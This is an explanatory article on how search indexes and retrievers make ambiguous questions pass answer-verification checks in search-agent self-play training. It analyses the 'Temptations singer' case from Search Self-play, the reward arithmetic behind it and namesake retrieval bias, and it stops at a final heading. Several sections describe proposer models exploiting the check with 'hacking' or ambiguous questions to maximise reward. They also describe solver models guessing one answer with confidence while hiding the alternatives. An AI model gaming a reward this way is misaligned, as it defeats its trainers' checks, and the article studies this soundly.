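# Retrieval bias and false answer verification: how a search index can make an ambiguous question look uniquely answerable

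## How search results are used to check whether a question has one answer

Retrieval bias is the tendency of a search system to return documents that favour some answers to a question over others that are equally correct. People who train and test language models that look things up need many questions that each have exactly one right answer. A common way to check a question is to run a search, give the documents to a model and see whether it arrives at the intended answer. If the documents show only one of several correct answers, the check wrongly passes the question as having a single answer, an error called false verification.

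### Search agents and how they learn

A search agent is a language model that answers questions by issuing search queries over several steps and reading the results. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely copied design. The model writes some reasoning and then a query between two special markers. The surrounding software detects the markers, runs the search and adds the results to the end of the text so far. The model then reasons again and either runs another search or commits to an answer. The loop ends when the model answers or has used up a fixed number of actions. One complete attempt is called a rollout.

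The documents an agent reads depend on an index and a retriever. The index is the collection of documents that the search tool can return, which in research is often a copy of Wikipedia from 2018. The retriever is the program that ranks those documents against a query and returns the first few, called the "top k". Some retrievers match words, while others, called dense retrievers, turn the query and documents into lists of numbers and compare those. The value of k can be very small. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) sets it to three.

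Many agents learn to search by reinforcement learning. The model makes attempts, each attempt earns a number called a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded behaviour more likely. In Search-R1 the reward is

r = EM(a_pred, a_gold)

where EM, for "exact match", is 1 if the agent's final answer is the same string as a_gold and 0 otherwise. Here a_gold is the reference answer, the one answer that the dataset or training system counts as correct. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) also lists a softer variant that gives partial credit for overlapping words. More elaborate schemes score the individual searches too, but Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, compared three of them with the plain exact-match reward and found the plain one best on average in three of five settings. So a great deal can hang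 on a single string.

In an invented example, the question is "Which novelist born in Port Arlen worked as a lighthouse keeper?" and the reference answer is Ines Calder. Suppose Tomas Wray, a much more obscure novelist, was also born in Port Arlen and kept a lighthouse. Wray is then an alternative answer, one that differs from the reference answer but satisfies every condition in the question, and an agent that finds him earns 0.

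The lost point also affects training. GRPO, a popular training method, compares each rollout's reward with the average reward for a group of rollouts on the same question. If two of four rollouts end in Calder and two in Wray, the average is 0.5. The Calder rollouts score half a point above it and the Wray rollouts half a point below, so the update makes the searching that led to Wray less likely, even though nothing was wrong with that searching.

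### Why documents do the checking

One can check a sum with a calculator and code by running tests. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) surveyed self-play training, in which a model invents tasks and then solves them, and found that existing studies cluster in domains where a program can check the answers. A program cannot compute the answer to a factual question such as who kept a particular lighthouse. If the answer is recorded anywhere, it is in documents, so documents are used to check it.

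Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue for this explicitly in *SPICE*. In their system, one model acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer reads a document, writes a question and extracts the reference answer from the text, and the solver must then answer without seeing the document. Because the method needs no code executor or hand-written validator, it can be used outside mathematics and programming.

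The proposer in SPICE gets the highest reward when half of the solver's attempts match the reference answer, which should favor questions at the edge of the solver's ability. But if the solver named each of the two novelists half the time, its answers would also match 50% of the time, so an ambiguous question can get the same reward as a hard one.

Search Self-play adds a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) check. A model answers the question without searching, using the documents the proposer retrieved while writing it, and the question is kept if the answer matches the reference. In *S3-R1*, Goel, Udathu and colleagues (2026) have a model answer twice, once from the question's source documents and once from the top 40 results of a word-matching retriever. They keep the question if the two answers share enough words. Both checks are reasonable tests of whether a question can be answered,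 but they don't establish that it has only one answer.

### Answerable and uniquely answerable

Write Q(x) for "x satisfies every condition in the question", and let A be the set of everything that does. For the Port Arlen question, A = {Calder, Wray}. Let E be the documents that the check has in hand, and A_E the set of answers that those documents support. Then:

- Answerability: the available evidence supports at least one answer, or |A_E| ≥ 1.
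- Uniqueness: exactly one answer satisfies the question, or |A| = 1. Spelled out for Calder, this is Q(Calder) and, for every y, if Q(y) then y = Calder.

A page that gives Calder's birthplace and her years at the lighthouse establishes Q(Calder). Uniqueness also requires that no other novelist satisfies Q, which the page does not establish. If the documents are accurate, everything in A_E is also in A. Finding exactly one answer in the documents therefore shows that A has at least one member but sets no upper limit on how many it has.

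To get from "one answer in the documents" to "one answer", the check needs the closed-world assumption: what is not in the collection is false. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, state it with K for the facts in a knowledge base and Kⁱ for an ideal one that holds every true fact in its domain. For any statement s,

s ∉ K ⇒ s ∉ Kⁱ.

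The closed-world assumption is sensible for a company's staff database, where someone who is not listed does not work there. Under the opposite, the open-world assumption, a missing statement may be true or false. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) gives the example of a knowledge base with 500 Bob Dylan songs and 1,000 artists who covered him. If it has no entry for Woody Guthrie covering Dylan, it should still return "maybe" when asked whether he ever did. A copy of Wikipedia is also incomplete, and three documents from that copy leave out even more, so a fact missing from either may still be true.

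Razniewski and colleagues call a weaker rule in between the partial completeness assumption. Under this rule, if the collection gives at least one value for a subject and a relation, there are assumed to be no others. A retrieval check more or less relies on this rule when it finds one novelist and treats that novelist as the only one. The rule is safe when a relation can have only one value. People have one birthplace, so a reliable document that gives Calder's birthplace fully answers "Where was Ines Calder born?" Razniewski and colleagues report that the rule works very well for birthplaces, but that it remained hard to predict whether a person had further spouses. The rule is no longer safe when the birthplace question is reversed to ask for a novelist born in Port Arlen, because more than one novelist could have been born there.

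Questions for search agents often go from a description to a name, a direction in which a unique answer isn't guaranteed. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) calls non-unique answers a common bottleneck and traces them to the practice of obscuring the names in a question to make it harder. A single document can occasionally establish that the answer is unique, if it states that Calder was the only such novelist or contains a list with a credible claim to be complete, but an ordinary biography does neither.

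*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) comes close to testing whether the reading model could detect that its documents are incomplete. It gave six models short cases in three versions that differed only in whether missing facts counted as unknown, as false, or as false only for listed kinds of fact. Individual models got all three versions right on between 18% and 99% of the 192 cases where the rule changes the right answer. Several models tended to make the more cautious mistake of answering "unknown" even where the prompt declared the source complete.

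Those prompts stated the rule explicitly. A plain RAG check has no such rule, since it only prompts the model for an answer. The software makes the closed-world assumption afterwards, when it records a question the model has answered as having only one answer.

Some developers distinguish between finding support for an answer and showing that it is the only one. *REDSearcher* (2026) tests whether the reference answer appears in the snippets of the top 50 search results, and separately discards questions for which an agent finds valid alternatives. *SearchArt* (2026) treats an attempt that matches the reference answer as evidence that the answer fits the question. It treats failure on every attempt as uninformative, because the question may be too hard or may have several answers. The verifier in *FineVerify* (2026) searches for evidence on each part of a question but is instructed not to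 propose other candidates, so it can judge Calder but will not suggest Wray. *Bathys* (2026) does look for competitors, and claims only that none turned up "within the inspected candidate scope", which is about as much as a search can establish.

### Five points where the evidence can tilt

Wray counts as evidence that the Port Arlen question has more than one answer only if a page about him is in the index, matches the query and ranks above the cutoff, and the reading model treats him as a possible answer. If any of these conditions fails, the question passes the check as having one answer.

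The check depends first on the index, because a search can't return a page that the index lacks. Zhao and colleagues compared the 2018 Wikipedia index with the supporting documents that three standard datasets list for their questions, and found that 295,331 of those documents were missing. Of the 9,000 training questions they had sampled, 3,321 lacked their evidence in the index. These counts cover only evidence for the reference answers. The study did not count missing pages for alternative answers, and there is little reason to expect the index to cover those better.

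Zhao and colleagues also found that an agent trained with the Search-R1 method answered 1,697 of those 3,321 questions correctly at least once. They attribute this largely to guesses from memory. A model can evidently produce the reference answer without the evidence for it. If its training data included Calder but not Wray, its memory biases the check toward Calder, just as a gap in the index would.

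The wording of the query also affects which candidates a search finds. A search for "novelists born in Port Arlen" could return documents about Wray, but a search for "Ines Calder lighthouse" is very unlikely to. Documents found by searching for the reference answer rather than the question are answer-conditioned evidence. A proposer accumulates them when it starts from an answer and collects facts about it, as in Search Self-play.

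An agent that starts from the question may also look mainly for supporting evidence once it has a guess. In *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), eleven models tried to work out a hidden rule about number triples by proposing triples. Without special instructions, every model proposed more triples that fitted its current guess than triples that contradicted it. Prompting the models to consider counterexamples raised their average success rate from 42% to 56%.

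Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, looked for the effect in search itself, using fictional collections of 19 to 29 documents. They put a wrong hypothesis in the user's request and recorded whether evidence for the right candidate still appeared in the search results. The share of trials where it appeared fell by 55.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 41 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.5 for Qwen3-Next. It barely changed for the other six models with usable results, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

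Ranking can also depend on surface features of a document. In *Masking or Mitigating?*, Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) gave six dense retrievers pairs of documents that contained the same fact and differed in one surface feature. The favoured document was shorter, was closer to the query's wording, had the fact nearer the top, or repeated the name more often. The preference was statistically significant in 21 of the 24 combinations of retriever and feature. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025), which introduced these tests, warns that a short irrelevant document may even outrank a relevant one.

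If Calder's page is two short sentences about the lighthouse, and Wray's is a long family history that mentions the lighthouse near the end, Calder's page will probably rank higher even if the evidence for both is equally strong. Using a language model to reword the query before searching reduced the average strength of these preferences by 54%, but 13 of the 24 remained significant. Popularity bias, a retriever's tendency to rank documents about well-known entities above equally relevant ones about obscure entities, would also count against Wray.

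A check can still include a low-ranked page if it uses enough documents. If Wray's page comes fifth, the check must use at least five. The S3-R1 check uses 40, while the agent in training gets five per turn for at most five turns. Goel and colleagues chose the long list to see whether a weak retriever could find the evidence at all, but it can also expose an ambiguous question. When both novelists appear among the 40 documents, the model may answer "Wray", which disagrees with the answer from the source documents, and the check then discards the question. The model may also answer "Calder", in which case the question stays. A long list is therefore a less reliable way to catch ambiguity than testing for it directly.

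Finally, the reading model may receive both pages and still have to name one person. Xiao and Yu also built result pages with one document for the right candidate, one for a wrong candidate and one neutral, then swapped the order of the right and wrong candidates' documents. Putting the wrong candidate's document on top had a detectable effect in nine of the ten models, raising the rate at which agents chose that candidate by 7.6 to 66 percentage points.

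When the models received all the evidence at the start, its order made no detectable difference for nine of the ten. A RAG check is more like this second setup, so order may matter less for it than for a solver that does its own searching. But these experiments always had one right candidate, which a careful reader could in principle find. With Calder and Wray, careful reading gives no reason to prefer either, and if a model replies with only one name, the reply doesn't show that it also saw the other.

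### How much a pass is worth

Such a check may achieve little. Suppose that, of 100 questions, 70 have one answer and 30 have several. The check passes 90% of the questions with one answer and rejects the rest because of misreadings and similar errors. It also passes 80% of the questions with several answers, because they too are answerable and the documents tend to favour the reference answer. The share of questions with several answers then falls only from 30% to about 28%.

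| | Questions | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 70 | 63 | 7 |
| Several correct answers | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 87 | 13 |

Of the 87 questions that pass the check, 63 (about 72%) have only one answer, compared with 70% of all questions before the check. More than half of the rejected questions also have only one answer. The overall pass rate of 87% is not evidence that the questions have only one answer, although it might look like a sign of a clean dataset.

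In general, if p is the share of unique questions at the start, s the rate at which the check passes them and f the rate at which it passes the others, the unique share afterwards is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

If s and f are equal, the unique share stays at p however strict the check is. A better reading model mostly raises s, which does not help much. If s rises to 100% and f stays at 80%, the unique share is about 74%. If s stays at 90% and f falls to 10%, only three ambiguous questions get through and the unique share rises to about 95%.

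## The "Temptations singer" question in Search Self-play

Search Self-play contains a well-documented case of false verification. Its RAG check passed the question "Temptations singer" with the reference answer Otis Williams, but the Temptations, an American vocal group, have had many singers since the 1960s, so the question has many correct answers. Lu and colleagues posted the paper in October 2025 and presented it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. The appendix prints the proposer's search and two of the solver's attempts, including the titles of the documents that each search returned, so readers can trace where the other correct answers were lost.

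### How the system makes and checks a question

A single language model plays both proposer and solver. Training starts from 50,000 answers, which Lu and colleagues sampled without their questions from the training sets of Natural Questions and HotpotQA, two standard question collections, and from another team's released training data. About 26% of the answers are people and 8% concern music. The proposer receives one answer and n, the number of searches that the question should require.

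The prompt instructs the proposer to work backwards from the answer: think of something related to it, search for a fact that links the two, treat that fact as the new target and repeat until the chain has n links. The question then starts from the far end of the chain. In one example in the paper, the answer was Castle Drogo, a country house in Devon. The proposer searched for its architect, Edwin Lutyens, then for his work with the garden designer Gertrude Jekyll, then for the garden they made at Hestercombe House. It then asked for the 20th-century castle in Devon by the architect who had created that garden with Jekyll. The solver identified Lutyens with its first search and the castle with its second.

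Before the solver sees a question, the software runs the RAG check. It gathers every document that the proposer's searches returned, adds four unrelated ones, and prompts the model to answer the question from the whole set after no more than 50 words of reasoning. If the model's answer matches the reference answer, the question goes to the solver; otherwise, the proposer earns 0. The prompt contains no instruction to check whether the documents support a second answer.

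The solver receives only the question. It makes five attempts, each with up to ten searches, and uses the same search tool as the proposer: a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and a dense retriever called E5 that returns the top three documents. As in Search-R1, an attempt earns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The proposer earns

r_propose = 1 − (share of the solver's attempts that match).

The proposer therefore does best when the solver fails. The check is meant to stop it from earning the maximum reward with nonsense questions that nobody can answer.

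### One search for "otis williams"

The prompt tells the proposer not to begin by searching for the answer itself. In the Temptations case it did so anyway. Its written reasoning mentioned looking for "associated" facts, but its only query was "otis williams", and the retriever returned three documents:

1. Otis Williams's own page, which describes him as a baritone singer and the founder and last surviving original member of the Temptations.
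2. A page about Charles Malik Whitfield, an actor best known for playing Otis Williams in a 1998 television miniseries.
3. A page about Johnny Otis, an American singer and bandleader whose printed extract does not mention the group.

The proposer concluded that the most prominent Otis Williams was a singer from the Temptations, and wrote its two-word question.

These are clear examples of answer-conditioned documents. Williams is the only Temptations singer named in the printed extracts, and the second document leads back to him. A careful human who had to answer "Temptations singer" from these documents would also say Otis Williams, so the check did not fail because of misreading. The phrase "last surviving original member" in the first document does hint that there were other members, but a model can give the short answer required without following up that hint.

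The same phrase could have made the question unambiguous. "Who is the last surviving original member of the Temptations?" has one answer, and the wording was available to the proposer. Its prompt also required every question to lead to a single, unambiguous answer. But the reward does not measure compliance with that rule, and it favors leaving the detail out. Given the more specific question, a solver would probably find the surviving founder on nearly every attempt, and the proposer's reward would then be close to 0.

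### What the solver found in the same index

Both printed attempts began by searching for the question itself. The first result was a page about Terry Weeks, which calls him "currently one of the lead singers" of the group. Weeks is therefore a second correct answer, and the search ranked him above the reference answer.

| Who searched | Query | Top three documents, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | otis williams | Otis Williams; Charles Malik Whitfield; Johnny Otis |
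| Both attempts | Temptations singer | Terry Weeks; Otis Williams; The Temptations |
| Attempt 1 | who is the singer in The Temptations | David Ruffin; The Temptations; Otis Williams |
| Attempt 1 | most famous singer in The Temptations | David Ruffin; Otis Williams; The Temptations |
| Attempt 2 | who is a singer of the Temptations | The Temptations; Otis Williams; The Temptations |
| Attempt 2 | singer of The Temptations | Otis Williams; The Temptations; Paul Williams |
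| Attempt 2 | temptations lead singer | Otis Williams; Terry Weeks; Terry Weeks |

(A title can appear twice because the index stores long pages as several passages.)

In attempt 1, the model noted after its second search that Ruffin, Williams and others had all sung with the group. It then decided it needed the main or most famous one, a condition not in the question. Its third search returned the same three documents as the second, in a different order. The model noted that none of them named a main singer, then answered "David Ruffin" and scored 0.

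In attempt 2, the model listed Otis Williams, Eddie Kendricks and Paul Williams as singers after its third search. It also added a condition by searching for the lead singer, and concluded that this "might be Otis Williams". The attempt earned 1, but the evidence that he was the lead singer was weak, and arguably weaker than the evidence in the attempt that earned nothing. The printed extracts describe Weeks, Ruffin and Paul Williams as lead singers, but describe Otis Williams only as a baritone and the founder.

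The proposer and the solver used the same index, retriever and three-document cutoff, so only the query differed between the proposer's single search and the solver's first one. That difference was enough to bring in Terry Weeks. Five of the solver's six different queries returned a page about a Temptations singer other than Otis Williams. The sixth returned the group's own page, which mentions "five male vocalists". The printed extracts identify eleven members of the group, including those named only in passing. The index held the alternatives, so they were missing from the check mainly because of the proposer's query.

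The cutoff may have contributed, since a longer list for "otis williams" might have included his bandmates, but the appendix shows only the top three results. The ranking also favours Williams. His page was among the top three for all six of the solver's queries, while no other singer's page appeared for more than two. Even with the page on Weeks, the model might still have answered "Otis Williams". Deliberately searching for rival answers is safer, and in *Bathys* one agent does this before it sees the reference answer.

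### Why an ambiguous question pays

Suppose the solver is equally likely to answer with any of five Temptations singers. Each attempt then has a 20% chance of matching the reference answer, and the proposer's expected reward is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The proposer would also expect 0.8 for a question with only one answer, so hard to find that the solver succeeds 20% of the time, because the formula uses only the success rate.

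More generally, a question with m equally likely answers has an expected reward of 1 − 1/m once it has passed the check. With two answers that is 0.5, and with ten it is 0.9. Including the check, the expected reward is

a(1 − s),

where a is the chance that the question passes and s is the solver's success rate. To earn a lot, the proposer needs questions that are easy for a model with its documents and hard for a model without them. A question that takes real detective work fits that description. So does a vague question about someone whose page the proposer has just retrieved, and it takes far less work to write. "Temptations singer" took one search.

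Lu and colleagues update the proposer with REINFORCE, a method that scales each update by the reward. In their formula, a rejected question has no effect because its reward is 0, while a reward of 0.8 makes the proposer more likely to search and write in the same way again. Over many steps, this would favour ambiguous questions that pass the check.

For the solver they use GRPO, with five attempts per question. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average for the five. If each attempt has a 20% chance of naming Otis Williams, the possible results are:

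| Attempts naming Williams | Chance | Proposer's reward | Advantage if Williams | Advantage if another singer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.8% | 1.0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 41.0% | 0.8 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.6 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 5.1% | 0.4 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.6% | 0.2 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 0 | 0 | – |

Most likely, exactly one of the five attempts names Williams. It gets an advantage of +0.8, and the other four get −0.2 each, even if they correctly named Ruffin, Weeks, Kendricks and Paul Williams. These advantages would be appropriate for a hard question with one answer, because the other four attempts would be wrong. In about a third of cases, no attempt names Williams. The solver's advantages are then all zero, so the question gives it no signal about which attempts were better, and the proposer gets the full reward of 1.0.

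The advantage applies to everything the model wrote in an attempt, including its search queries, but not to the text the searches returned. Both printed attempts began with the same query, so their effects on that query oppose each other. That leaves the differences between the attempts: the wording ("who is a singer" or "who is the singer"), the number of searches (four or three), and the name given. None of these differences made one attempt better than the other, but training would treat them as if they had.

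An ambiguous question that passes the check may misdirect the solver more than once, because the software reuses accepted questions. Many proposed questions fail the check, so the software fills the gaps in each training batch from a store of previously accepted questions, which it empties every ten steps. This reuse improved results in a comparison using Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a model with seven billion parameters. Lu and colleagues got an average benchmark score of 48.7 with it, compared with 44.4 when they never emptied the store and 42.4 when the proposer had to write new questions until the batch was full.

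Later designers have found other faults with success rate as a measure of difficulty. Tan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SearchMaster*, call it "a coarse signal" because it does not distinguish a quick lookup from a question that needs many searches. Their self-play system gives a question only a base reward of 0.2 if all attempts succeed or all fail. Otherwise the reward rises with the number of different queries in the shortest successful attempt, up to ten. If the printed four-query attempt were the shortest success, "Temptations singer" would earn

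0.2 + 0.8 × 4/10 = 0.52,

before a separate penalty for opening too many documents. That is less than 0.8, and a lucky guess after one query would cut it to 0.28. Still, a solver that can't tell which singer to name may keep searching for longer, so ambiguity could raise this reward as well.

Tan and colleagues also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With one match in five, the standard deviation is 0.4, so +0.8 becomes +2 and −0.2 becomes −0.5. Valid answers that didn't match still get a negative advantage.

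### Can unrelated documents expose another singer?

Lu and colleagues knew that a proposer could exploit the check, and they call questions that do this "hacking" questions. In their main example, a proposer reads five biographies and asks, "Who is the earliest-born individual?" A model given those five biographies can answer by comparing the dates, but a solver searching all of Wikipedia cannot know which five people the question is about.

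To fix this, Search Self-play added unrelated documents to the check, drawn at random from other searches in the same training batch. The paper tested the fix by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of the model already tuned to follow instructions, under five settings and scoring the resulting agents on standard benchmarks. GeneralQA is the average score on three benchmarks made up mostly of questions about single facts, and Multi-HopQA is the average on four benchmarks whose questions require combining several facts.

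| Check used in training | GeneralQA | Multi-HopQA |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| Check with 0 unrelated documents | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| Check with 1 unrelated document | 58.5 | 36.9 |
| Check with 4 unrelated documents | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| Check with 7 unrelated documents | 57.8 | 35.9 |

The same model averaged 48.2 and 36.5 before any self-play, so training without the check barely helped. Adding the check, even with no unrelated documents, raised the averages by another 9 points on GeneralQA and 1.5 on Multi-HopQA, so it makes the questions much more useful for training even if it misses some errors.

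The effect of the unrelated documents is less clear. Adding four of them raised the score by 1.5 points on GeneralQA and 3.4 on Multi-HopQA compared with none, and Lu and colleagues chose to use four. But adding one document did not help on GeneralQA and lowered the Multi-HopQA score by 1.3 points, and adding seven gave lower scores than none on both. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop at seven to confusion during the check. The table has one score for each setting, and most of the benchmarks contributed 500 questions. With that many questions, sampling gives each average a standard error of a little over one point, though comparisons between agents tested on the same questions are somewhat more precise. The 1.5-point gain could easily be due to chance. The 3.4-point gain is less likely to be, but the lower scores with one and seven documents are a reason for caution.

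Adding random documents should make the check more likely to reject the "earliest-born individual" question, because almost any biography could be about someone born earlier. If the people in the random biographies have birth dates spread like those of the original five, one extra biography has a one in six chance of being about the earliest-born person in the set. With four extra biographies, the chance that one of them is about the earliest-born person is four in nine. The model would then name that person instead, and the check would reject the question.

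A random document, however, exposes the ambiguity of "Temptations singer" only if it mentions another singer from the group. About 8.4% of the answers in the training set concern music. Suppose that documents turn up in the same proportion, and that one in every hundred music documents is about another Temptations singer, which is surely an overestimate. A random document then has a 0.084% chance of being one of them. With four documents, the chance that at least one is rises to about 0.3%, or one check in 300, and with seven it is about 0.6%. In nearly every check, Otis Williams would remain the only Temptations singer among the documents, and a competent reader would pick him out without much trouble.

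Lu and colleagues argue that random documents force the proposer to write questions whose answers are "strongly and uniquely supported by the searched evidence". That standard is too weak here, because the documents the proposer had found already supported Otis Williams and nobody else. It is unclear from the appendix whether the check that accepted the question included unrelated documents, but they would have made little difference. The three documents from the solver's first search would have been a much better test than any number of random ones.

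The benchmark scores measure the trained solver, not the questions it trained on, so they cannot show whether the unrelated documents reduced ambiguity. The gain at four documents could have come from fewer "earliest-born" questions, fewer wrong reference answers or a more useful mix of difficulty, even if there were just as many questions like "Temptations singer" as before. The drop at seven doesn't show that ambiguity increased, either. A check that makes the reading model answer wrongly also rejects good questions, and losing those could hurt the solver more than cleaner data helps it.

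Designers also can't simply penalise the proposer for questions that fail. When Lu and colleagues tried a reward of −0.1 instead of 0, the share of valid questions collapsed towards zero. The penalty pushed the proposer away from its current behaviour, which made its output more random and even less likely to pass. The solver's reward still went up, because it was training repeatedly on a shrinking supply of old questions. A stricter test for uniqueness would reject more questions, so penalising each rejection would carry the same risk.

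### How common such questions are

Lu and colleagues do not report how many accepted questions had several answers. They present "Temptations singer" as an example of a type, and another of their printed examples has the answer George Smith, a name several people share. Some of their other measurements give only indirect evidence of how common such questions were.

Search Self-play reports that the share of proposed questions that passed validation rose from near zero to about 50% during training, and interprets the rise as better question writing. That is probably true in part, since early failures would include malformed questions and wrong answers. But the share would rise in the same way if the proposer were getting better at writing questions to suit its own documents.

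The solver's success rate during training is similarly hard to interpret. It rose at first and later dipped slightly, which Lu and colleagues take as crucial evidence that the proposer had learned to write harder questions. A growing share of ambiguous questions would also cause a dip. But they also had another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, rate the questions' difficulty from 1 to 5, and the ratings rose over training. The rating prompt defines difficulty by how much reasoning and searching a question needs, so a two-word question about a famous group would presumably score low, and ambiguity probably doesn't explain the whole dip. However, they gave the rating model only the question and didn't ask it whether the answer was unique.

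An experiment in which only the solver learned and the proposer stayed fixed gives a rough ceiling on the share of ambiguous questions. The solver's average reward levelled off near 0.9. Suppose that every miss came from questions with five equally likely answers, and that the solver always got the other questions right. The solver would then miss four in five ambiguous questions, so if f is their share, 0.8f = 0.1 and f is 12.5%. The true share could be higher, because this estimate leaves out ambiguous questions for which the solver had settled on the reference answer, a real possibility when it sees the same questions repeatedly. The share could also be higher for a proposer that had been rewarded for the solver's failures, which this one had not yet been.

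Results from another system suggest that questions a solver fails to answer often lack a unique answer. *FORT-Searcher* (2026) describes a pipeline that generates search questions. Annotators examined a sample of its questions that had initially gone unsolved and found that only 72% had a unique answer, rising to 90% after the pipeline refined them. These percentages do not carry over to Search Self-play, which is a different pipeline. But Search Self-play rewards its proposer most for questions the solver fails to answer.

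A direct audit would inspect the questions and answers used in training. *False Frontiers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for *Dr. Zero* (2026), a later self-play system, and counted, among other things, how often a correct response got no credit because the reference answer was wrong. Lu and colleagues report no such count for Search Self-play. That count would also miss the Temptations question, because its reference answer, "Otis Williams", is correct but is wrongly treated as the only correct answer.

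Despite this uncertainty, the overall training gains are large and consistent. All nine models that Lu and colleagues trained improved on all seven benchmarks. The table gives the averages for five of the models.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 22.3 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.5 | 49.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 36.7 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 55.1 | 58.5 |
| Search-R1-7B (already trained to search) | 53.9 | 55.7 |

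Some of the 26-point gain for the base model probably comes from learning to follow instructions and use the search tool, since the instruction-tuned version started 19 points higher but finished less than one point ahead. Even so, ambiguous questions did not stop the method from working.

That could mean there are very few of them, or that there are many and each does little harm. Rewarding "Otis Williams" doesn't teach the solver anything false about the Temptations, and the arbitrary pushes towards one wording or another may largely cancel out across thousands of questions. Such questions could have a more lasting effect on how the solver behaves when it finds several answers. In both printed attempts, the model noticed that the group had several singers, added a condition of its own and named one person without mentioning the others. Training rewarded one of those guesses. The benchmarks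 would hardly reveal this habit, because their judge also compares each reply with a reference answer and gives full marks to a confident guess that happens to match.

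## People and places that share a name

A question can be ambiguous because it contains a name that several people or places share. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) gives the example "What is the primary use of Lake Whitney?" Lake Whitney in Connecticut is a reserve water source, while Lake Whitney in Texas is used for flood control. If a search returns only pages about the Texas lake, a model that reads them will answer "flood control" with no sign that there is a second lake.

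### How the proposer settled on one George Smith

Lu and colleagues print a run of Search Self-play in which the proposer received the answer "George Smith" and had to write a question that takes three searches. Its first query was "Who is George Smith and what is he known for?", and the retriever returned three pages:

1. George P. Smith, a politician from Alberta, Canada (1873–1942).
2. George Smith, an English businessman and historian (1800–1868).
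3. George Smith, an artist who died in 1776.

The model chose the politician because his page gave it "a specific context", and it did not look for other George Smiths. Wikipedia has pages about many others, including one who translated the Epic of Gilgamesh in the 1870s and another George P. Smith, who shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. These two are probably better known than the Alberta politician, so fame doesn't explain this ranking. When dozens of pages match a name about equally well, small differences in wording can decide which three the search returns.

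After three more searches, the proposer asked for the politician whose trading store turned a small Alberta community into a hub for the fur trade. The solver's first two searches returned three other Alberta politicians. One of them, Cornelius Hiebert, had helped set up a general store in a new village, which fits part of the description. The third search ranked George P. Smith first, and the solver answered with his name.

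This question is much better than "Temptations singer" because it describes the politician without naming him, and the description rules out the historian and the artist. The narrow choice at the start did little harm because the shared name appears only in the answer. If the proposer had asked "Where was George Smith born?", there would have been a separate answer for each George Smith.

A shared name in the answer can cause a different error, in which a wrong answer is marked correct. The model that marks the solver's attempts is given the question, the reply and the reference answer, but no documents. If a solver had wrongly chosen the historian and replied "George Smith", its reply would have matched the reference answer exactly.

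### Famous and obscure namesakes in 2021

Chen, Gudipati and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP*, tested whether retrievers can tell namesakes apart. They collected about 7,300 names that several Wikipedia entries share and wrote questions about the bearers of each name. They call each group of namesakes and its questions an AmbER set, short for "ambiguous entity retrieval". They counted the bearer with the most Wikipedia page views in October 2019 as the most famous, and dropped any name whose top two bearers were less than 10% apart in page views.

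Each question had to contain enough information to identify one of the people or places that share a name. "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?" qualifies because it fits a trombonist called Abe Lincoln and not the president, whereas "Where was Abe Lincoln born?" could refer to either man.

Chen and colleagues compared four retrievers. TF-IDF matches words and gives rare ones more weight. DPR is an early dense retriever. BLINK and Bootleg identify which entity a name refers to and rank pages accordingly. The table shows the percentage of questions for which each retriever ranked the right page first.

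| Retriever | People: most famous | People: less famous | Other things: most famous | Other things: less famous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 28.2 | 7.3 | 21.7 | 5.4 |
| DPR | 19.6 | 7.9 | 49.2 | 22.2 |
| BLINK | 40.5 | 24.6 | 44.7 | 24.9 |
| Bootleg | 77.1 | 59.1 | 69.5 | 49.3 |

Every retriever did worse on questions about the less famous namesakes, and the gap tended to widen with the difference in page views. Because a low score could just mean that a retriever is bad at finding obscure pages, Chen and colleagues also checked for confusion between namesakes by counting how often the wrong one's page outranked the right one's. With DPR, this happened for 2.6% of questions about the most famous person with a name and 27% of questions about the others.

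The questions were clear enough for human readers. Seven volunteers went through about 120 of them, each paired with three pages about namesakes, and picked the right page for 100% of the questions about people and 97.9% of the others. Bootleg, the best retriever on questions about people, scored 79.6% on them.

The reading model was not the main problem either. On questions about things other than people, a model given the right page scored 85.1 for the most famous bearers of a name and 81.8 for the rest, on a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words. When it was given DPR's top 20 documents instead, the scores fell to 31.3 and 20.4, and the gap between the two groups grew from 3.3 points to 10.9.

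A retriever can show this bias without having learned who is famous. TF-IDF only counts words, yet its gap is among the largest. Chen and colleagues suggest that famous entities have longer pages, which repeat the relevant words more often.

These questions all had one right answer, so they do not directly measure how often a check misses an ambiguous question. Ambiguous questions are probably harder for retrievers. If a retriever ranks the president above the trombonist when the question mentions a musical instrument, it should be even less likely to find the trombonist when the question is only "Where was Abe Lincoln born?"

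### Whether newer retrievers have the same bias

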